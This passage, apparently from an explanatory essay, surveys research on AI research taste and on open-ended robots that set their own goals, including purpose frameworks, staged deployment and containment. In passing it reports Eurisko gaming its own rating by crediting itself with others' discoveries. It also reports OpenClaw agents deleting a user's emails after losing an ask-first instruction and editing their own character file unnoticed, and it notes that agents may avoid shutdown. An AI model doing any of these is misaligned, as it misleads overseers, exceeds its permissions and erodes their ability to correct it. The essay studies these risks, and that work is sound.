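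Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals answered the same question. It matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where guessing would get about half right. Baig and colleagues found that models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question better, although the instructions told them not to concentrate on that. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that models judge proposals by how helpful they are to whoever asked, while the experts use a different standard.

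The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's ordinary work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65% in October 2026, measured against the standard Epoch expects of people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in a new round in November met that standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A serious weakness in their judgement was that they preferred their own output to better work by people.

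Epoch's test is closer to real research than choosing between two short proposals, because the models have to gather information and decide what to do with it. But the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and all of them came from one organisation, whose own view of good work determined the grades.

### Written rules for what is interesting

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, tried to write a sense of what is interesting directly into a program. The program, AM, explored mathematics without trying to prove anything. It started with about a hundred basic concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and rating how interesting they were. It kept a list of possible tasks and always did the one with the highest rating.

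One of AM's rules was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had reached the idea of a number's divisors, this rule led it to numbers with very few of them, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM then conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, a central fact of number theory. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

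Then AM ran out of good ideas. Lenat said this was because rules suited to sets were less useful for numbers, and because AM could invent concepts but not new rules. His next program, Eurisko, could also change its own rules. It designed fleets that helped Lenat win a national space-battle game tournament in 1981 and 1982. Eurisko also rated its rules by how useful they had been, but one rule got a high rating without finding anything, by adding its own name to the list of those responsible for other rules' discoveries.

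Lenat and John Seely Brown later gave another reason for AM's early success. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language designed with mathematics in mind, so a small random change to the program often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. As the concepts became more complicated, fewer changes produced anything meaningful. AM's success at finding interesting concepts had therefore come partly from its programming language, and that advantage didn't extend to new areas.

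More recent work tries to learn the rules. In 2025 George Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write short programs that score how interesting a mathematical concept is, then improved the programs with an evolutionary algorithm. The resulting scores were better than hand-written ones at guiding a system to discover elementary number theory. This automates much of what Lenat did by hand. But mathematicians already considered elementary number theory important, so the experiment tests whether a system can learn to find the sort of thing they value. A score that led to an unfamiliar theory would be harder to evaluate, since somebody would first have to decide whether the theory was any good.

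### The same ideas from every model

A researcher who asks a model for an interesting problem may get the same answer as everyone else. In their 2025 paper on an "artificial hivemind", Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. The models came from different companies, so switching to a competitor's model wouldn't have helped much.

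Chen and colleagues' agents also tended to converge on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own answers after removing the sycophantic ones, an approach from a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used the same general type of training. Scores kept rising while the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly, so the convergence did no obvious harm. Small variations on a good method are often enough to improve a score.

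Chen and colleagues then ran two experiments in which the agents could only use methods that another model rated sufficiently novel. On a scale from 1 to 100, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas averaged 36 and 41, so by this measure the agents were no less original than the people even without the novelty requirement. In a broader test of the models' behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

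The similarity of models' suggestions matters more when people rely on them to choose problems. If a hundred laboratories each ask for a research idea and all receive one of the same two, they will work on at most two problems. A test that marks one suggestion at a time would miss this, because each suggestion might be sensible. Instructing a model to be different can make its suggestions more varied, but people still won't know which of the unusual ones are worth a year's work.

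### Do models lack judgement, or do people lack a standard?

Models may do badly at choosing problems because they have little sense of what matters. Or the tests may be at fault, because if experts can't agree on which problems matter, a model has nothing definite to learn.

The 53% agreement in TASTE seems to support the second explanation, but low agreement doesn't prove that there is no standard. Suppose every pair of proposals has a right answer, and each expert independently finds it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

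p² + (1 − p)²

which is 53% when p is about 0.62. The experts could therefore share a standard and each apply it correctly more often than not, but with so many mistakes that they hardly seem to agree. In that case, more opinions would help. A majority of 25 such experts would be right nearly 90% of the time. If the experts have no common standard, a majority vote will only reveal which view is more popular.

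Baig and colleagues' recordings of the discussions help to decide between these possibilities. About 37% of the disagreements arose because someone misread a proposal, found the text confusing, was unsure about the question or didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% were about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. Only 21% were about how much weight to give a project's importance, novelty or chance of success, and the remaining 19% had other causes. The first two groups, about 60% of the disagreements, weren't about values. Careful reading could resolve many of these, and experiments could resolve others.

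This suggests that both explanations are partly right. On the 92 clearest pairs, people have something like a shared standard, and models are worse than other experts at applying it. On most other pairs, the labels are too unreliable to show whether a model is right. Ten researchers are also too few to represent a field, and they may share blind spots.

More human ratings may not be enough to train better judgement. Jiang and colleagues found that models' ratings matched people's less well where people disagreed, as they often do in research. Bowkis, Davidsen Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that where people can't reliably check automated research, it could convince them that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them.

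Researchers could instead train models on what happened to past projects. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* describes a test that ranks papers by how quickly other papers cite them. If one paper gains 20 citations in ten months and another gains 50, the second counts as the better choice. This doesn't require experts, and it uses what other researchers did instead of what they said they liked. But researchers may cite a paper because its topic is fashionable, and a model trained this way would tend to recommend fashionable topics. It would also have trouble identifying research that succeeds slowly. Number theory had few practical uses for a long time before it became the basis of much of modern cryptography, so a recommendation to study it for its usefulness might have taken a century to confirm.

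A more direct test is practical for short projects. Researchers could ask both experts and models to choose between paired proposals, then carry out both projects in every pair. Chen and colleagues' agents need only about half an hour of training on one GPU to try a method, so agents could carry out hundreds of small projects. The results would settle factual disagreements, such as whether a technique works in new situations. Somebody would still have to decide whether a small step toward preventing a disaster is worth more than a complete solution to a minor nuisance.

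## How can a robot that sets its own goals stay useful and safe?

A household robot needs some idea of what matters in its owner's home, though it doesn't need to know which research problems matter. If she lets it explore freely while she is out, it may spend the day studying shadows, or empty her handbag to see what is inside. With exact instructions, it will learn only what she thought to ask for, and it will be no help when she brings home something new.

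In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues propose telling the robot what people want in general and letting it work out the rest. They revised and extended the proposal in 2025.

### Purposes, needs and missions

A human purpose is something a designer or user wants in any setting, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The robot must have its own version of each purpose. Some of these versions are needs, which the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged, avoiding obstacles or improving the robot's predictions. Others are missions, which the robot acquires later, mostly from what users tell or show it. It can also invent missions, but only to serve needs or missions it already has. A goal is specific to one setting, such as getting these bananas into that basket.

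Formally, the robot summarises what it observes as a point e in a space E, and a utility function U gives each point a number. A purpose is the set of points with non-zero utility:

P = {e ∈ E : U(e) ≠ 0}

Utilities can be negative, so a purpose can consist entirely of outcomes to avoid. Outcomes outside the purpose all have a utility of zero, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer one of them to another. This makes zero more important than in an ordinary ranking. Adding 1 to every utility would keep the outcomes in the same order, but the purpose would then include outcomes that nobody cares about.

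For a mission, the robot also needs a translation h from its own summary of a situation to the user's. The utility of a point is then U(h(e)), where U is now the user's utility function. If the translation is wrong, the robot will pursue something the user doesn't want.

### Sorting fruit in two kitchens

Suppose e is 1 if the fruit is sorted and 0 if it isn't, and the utility is 1 when e = 1 and 0 when e = 0. The purpose is then the single point e = 1, but it leads to different goals in different kitchens. In Baldassarre and colleagues' examples, one goal is to put bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and another is to put apples in a pot and pears on a plate. Now suppose the robot tells kinds of fruit apart by colour.

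| | First kitchen | Second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 3 bananas, 2 pineapples | 2 red apples, 2 green apples, 2 green pears |
| Containers | Basket and case | Pot and plate |
| Sorted, to the owner | Bananas in one, pineapples in the other | Apples in one, pears in the other |
| Sorted, to the robot | Yellow fruit in one, brown in the other | Red fruit in one, green in the other |

There are 32 ways to divide the fruit in the first kitchen between the two containers, and the robot and its owner agree on the two that count as sorted. In the second kitchen there are 64 ways. The robot and its owner each count two of them as sorted, but not the same two.

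Baldassarre and colleagues define alignment as agreement on the states of the world that satisfy a purpose. They compare states of the world because a person and a robot observe and represent a kitchen differently. By this definition, the robot is aligned in the first kitchen and misaligned in the second, although nothing inside it has changed. The owner could watch it work perfectly with bananas for a month and have no warning of the misalignment.

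### Four problems to solve

Baldassarre and colleagues identify four problems, one of which is matching the robot's purposes to people's. A designer can build a purpose in, but may get it wrong. A user can describe it in words, which are ambiguous, or give examples, which take time and may not generalise. How much the user wants also matters. She may be satisfied if the robot can produce either of the two sorted arrangements, or she may want it to master both so that she can choose later. A robot that always succeeds at one arrangement and never at the other fully meets the first standard, but scores only 1/2 on the second. The 1/2 comes from the formula for unknown tasks, with the probability spread evenly over the outcomes that satisfy the purpose.

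A robot with several purposes also has to arbitrate between them. One method is to add up their utilities, each multiplied by a priority π:

U(total) = Σᵢ πᵢUᵢ(eᵢ)

Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a robot with a need to recharge and a mission to visit a person during the day. The need has a priority of 2 and the mission has a priority of 10. Suppose a visit has a utility of 1, and the utility of charging rises from 0 to 4 as the battery runs down. Multiplying priority by utility makes a visit always worth 10 and charging at most 8, so the robot keeps visiting until its battery is flat. If the user reduces the mission's priority to 5, the robot will charge once the utility of charging passes 2.5. In their scenario, the robot also sometimes passes close to the person while they sleep at night, so the user gives night visits a negative utility.

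A weighted sum can be unsafe because enough benefit to one purpose can outweigh harm to another. Baldassarre and colleagues therefore also allow a strict order, in which the robot must satisfy its safety purposes before it pursues any others.

The other two problems are grounding and competence. Grounding means turning a general purpose into goals for a particular setting. The robot has to recognise the fruit and containers in front of it and work out which arrangements would satisfy the purpose. Competence means learning to bring those arrangements about. The robot can give itself a reward of 1 when it observes a goal state and 0 otherwise, and practise as a goal-setting robot normally would.

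The framework paper illustrates these ideas with scenarios and reports no robot experiments. It states the problem precisely, but other work has to test whether a robot learns better with a purpose than without one.

### Directing curiosity toward blue cubes

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested part of the idea in simulation. A robot arm stood on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. A user told it to "learn to manipulate blue objects" (or green ones), without saying what it would have to do with them. An object detector listed what was on the table, and a language model picked the objects that were relevant to the purpose. The arm then began its practice near a relevant cube and received the reward

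r = d + n + l

with equal weight on each part. Here d is the curiosity reward based on disagreement between predictors. The other two are 1 or 0: n is 1 when the hand is within 15 cm of a relevant cube, and l is 1 when the cube is at least 5 cm above where it started.

After practice, the arm had to achieve 24 goals given as pictures. Six were postures, two involved reaching for a cube, eight involved pushing a cube to within 15 cm of a target, and eight involved putting a cube in the correct box. The researchers compared their system with LEXA, the curious agent they had built it from, and with their own version of ALAN, whose code wasn't available. ALAN also starts near objects and is rewarded for changing its surroundings.

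The robot with a purpose did clearly better than the other two on goals that involved the relevant cube. It learned to put that cube in a box, which the others never began to learn. It lost some ability with the other cube, as expected if practice time is limited.

Each condition had only three training runs, or nine for LEXA, so small differences could be luck. The design also makes it hard to tell how much the focus itself helped, because lifting a cube is part of putting it in a box, and neither of the other systems got a reward for lifting. A useful test would be a robot with the same two bonuses for all three cubes. The language model's task was also easy, since deciding that the blue cube is relevant to blue objects takes little judgement.

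### From a vague request to a mission

Owners will often be less clear than that. In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) wrote 45 vague requests for three tasks, such as "Place the apples where they belong". A language model asked questions until the user confirmed that it had understood. This took an average of 4.5 rounds with words alone and 3 when the user also supplied a picture of the desired result. Without questions, the model's description of the task was noticeably further from what the user meant, even with a picture.

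Other language models then divided the purpose into missions and wrote a "drive" for each, a number that falls to zero when the robot has fulfilled the mission. If x is the position of a red apple and the right half of the table starts at 0.5, the drive for moving the apple to that half is max(0, 0.5 − x). The drive is 0.3 when the apple is at 0.2 and zero when it is at 0.6.

An expert checked the drives and rejected 6 of 15 sets for the hardest task, stacking cylinders by size. Most of the failures came from requests that were still ambiguous. The models often generated different drives on each attempt at these requests, and Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues suggest using this variation as a signal to ask the user more questions.

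Their worked example has four missions: red apple in hand, red apple on the right, green apple in hand and green apple on the left. Once the red apple is in place, a robot that holds the green apple over the left side fulfils three missions. If it puts the apple down, it fulfils only two. A robot that only tried to reduce its total drive would therefore never let go. Whether this happens depends on how the robot combines its drives, which is the arbitration problem again.

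The method did work on a simpler job, in which the robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials, the robot consistently finished in three or four steps, close to the minimum. This is good evidence that a conversation can produce a usable preference, but the robot had little to discover in this job.

### Safety checks that go out of date

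A robot with the right purpose can still do damage while it learns. For example, a robot that learns by trial and error may find out that vases are fragile by breaking one. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) call one version of this problem "selective discovery", where a search must find good options without ever trying a catastrophic one. They suggest a simple benchmark in which a program has to find as many new ways of moving as possible without hitting a wall.

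Ecoffet and colleagues think open-ended systems are especially hard to control because designers influence the results so indirectly. The designer wants a useful robot but rewards it for something like novelty, and the robot may come to pursue something different from both. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop a technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, which leads to faster progress but also to new weapons. The other controls what each scientist works on and may share, which seems likely to slow progress greatly. The researchers don't claim to know the best arrangement between these extremes. The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders have produced tame foxes in 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

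Hughes and colleagues add that an open-ended system is more dangerous when it acts directly on the world. They hope that methods for safe exploration in reinforcement learning, such as penalties for large side effects, will also work for these systems.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, concentrate on the timing of safety checks. Let Rₜ(A) be the harm that an inspector at time t expects from a behaviour A, and let ε be the most they will accept. A check fails to carry over if there are times t < t′ < t* with

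Rₜ(A at t′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A at t*) > ε

Suppose an inspector certifies robots whose expected damage is at most 10 cents per attempt. In its first month, a robot only pushes things, with an expected damage of 2 cents, and the inspector correctly certifies it. In its third month, it learns to throw things, with an expected damage of $3. The robot is still certified, although the inspector never assessed throwing.

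Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, because by definition some of their later behaviour is always harder to foresee. This is true for an observer who stops watching, but the same definition requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. Their argument therefore supports checking the system repeatedly, which they also recommend. Unpredictable behaviour isn't necessarily harmful either. For example, a chess program's moves can be hard to predict but harmless.

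One suggestion is to keep exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, but this also needs a fixed limit. If a robot may push 10% faster each day than it safely did the day before, and starts at 10 cm per second, it will be pushing at about 174 cm per second after 30 days. Each increase is small, but a cup that survived the first push might break by the last.

A robot can also lose the limits it was given. Sheth and colleagues describe an incident with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's computer. The user had told the agent to ask before acting, but the program lost that instruction when it compressed its memory, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing its own character, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two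 weeks. These agents were not fully open-ended, but the incidents are a good reason to keep a robot's safety rules somewhere it can't edit or lose them.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. They don't prove this, and it seems too strong, because a better simulator could let a robot try more new things per hour and catch more of the dangerous ones. But the conflict is real when the amount of checking is fixed. If people can inspect 20 new behaviours a day and the robot produces 200, they must either slow it down or let 180 through uninspected.

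### Playgrounds

Since no check will catch everything, designers must also decide which failures they can tolerate. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) compares this to building a playground. Children will fall, so the builder keeps the equipment low and the ground soft. They argue that the remaining risk from a robot is acceptable only if the harm is credibly limited, the people responsible can justify who bears it, and they can change their assessment later. On this view, a robot that drops a wooden cube every day may be acceptable, but one with a tiny chance of burning down the house is not.

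Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in stages. Engineers first make the robot reliable and remove misleading features, such as eyes that can't see. Next they match it to a suitable setting. People then evaluate what it learns in public places before anyone uses it at home. This order is debatable because museum visitors, unlike someone who buys a robot, haven't agreed to be around an experimental one. But museum staff can watch the robot, and the framework requires that they be able to stop it.

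Cloos and colleagues propose giving an agent a playground where it is free to play, and having it follow instructions strictly in other settings, such as a road or a factory. Their simulated island was a playground of this kind. Each agent ran in isolation from the internet and from the simulator's code, and the software recorded everything it did. An agent that throws a rock at something there uses a little computing time but damages nothing outside the simulation.

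A contained world makes exploring dangerous behaviour much less risky, but designers shouldn't assume they know everything that world allows. A gap in the containment could surprise them, as the mid-jump throw did on the island. The off switch should also be out of the agent's reach, since the theorem about keeping options open suggests that many objectives would give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

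The harder step is moving the robot from simulation to a real kitchen. A robot may learn in simulation that cups bounce, and so that it can throw them safely. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest practising the move by training the robot in a crude simulator and testing it in a more accurate one, though even the better simulator will leave things out. Agents that store what they learn as written notes have an advantage, because an engineer can read the notes and delete the one about throwing before the robot handles real cups. The robot could still learn to throw cups again, so someone would have to keep checking its notes.

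### Could such a robot still surprise its owner?

The purpose framework seems to give up much of the appeal of a robot with its own interests. Baldassarre and colleagues write that robots' purposes come entirely from their designers and users. A robot like this might find a clever way to sort fruit, but it apparently couldn't discover that its owner would be better off with something else.

Sheth and colleagues describe constraints as a way to shape exploration without fully specifying goals. A purpose that consists of things to avoid does this. Suppose a robot can tell 1,000 outcomes apart and its owner rules out 50 as dangerous. If the robot also needs to keep learning, it can explore the other 950 without her having to list them. It might learn to roll a ball into the bell in time with her radio, which she would never have thought to ask for.

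A purpose that describes what the owner wants can leave the robot less room to find better goals than she had in mind. Suppose her mission is to have fruit sorted by kind, and the robot happens to put the ripest fruit of every kind in one bowl, so that she eats it before it spoils. This arrangement has a utility of 0 under that mission, the same as fruit all over the floor, so the robot has no reason to repeat it or show it to her. If her purpose had been to waste less food, the arrangement would have scored well. But a broad purpose is also easier to satisfy in ways she would hate, such as feeding all the fruit to the dog.

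Baldassarre and colleagues also mention that new purposes could start with the robot. It discovers goals by itself, people approve some of them, and it builds a mission from the approved examples. The owner then needs only to recognise a good idea, like the visitors who bred pictures on Picbreeder. But this takes up her attention. If a robot makes 5,000 attempts a day and shows her only the most promising 1%, she will have 50 clips to watch every evening.

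The objection still holds for ideas that take a long time to appreciate. The student in Callard's music class was bored before she came to love symphonies, and an owner who rejects a goal after one clip may be making a similar mistake. A robot bound to its owner's purposes would have to drop the goal. In the owner's kitchen that loss seems acceptable, because otherwise she would have to live with every idea the robot adopts. In a simulated playground, the robot could pursue the goal for a year and then show her the results.
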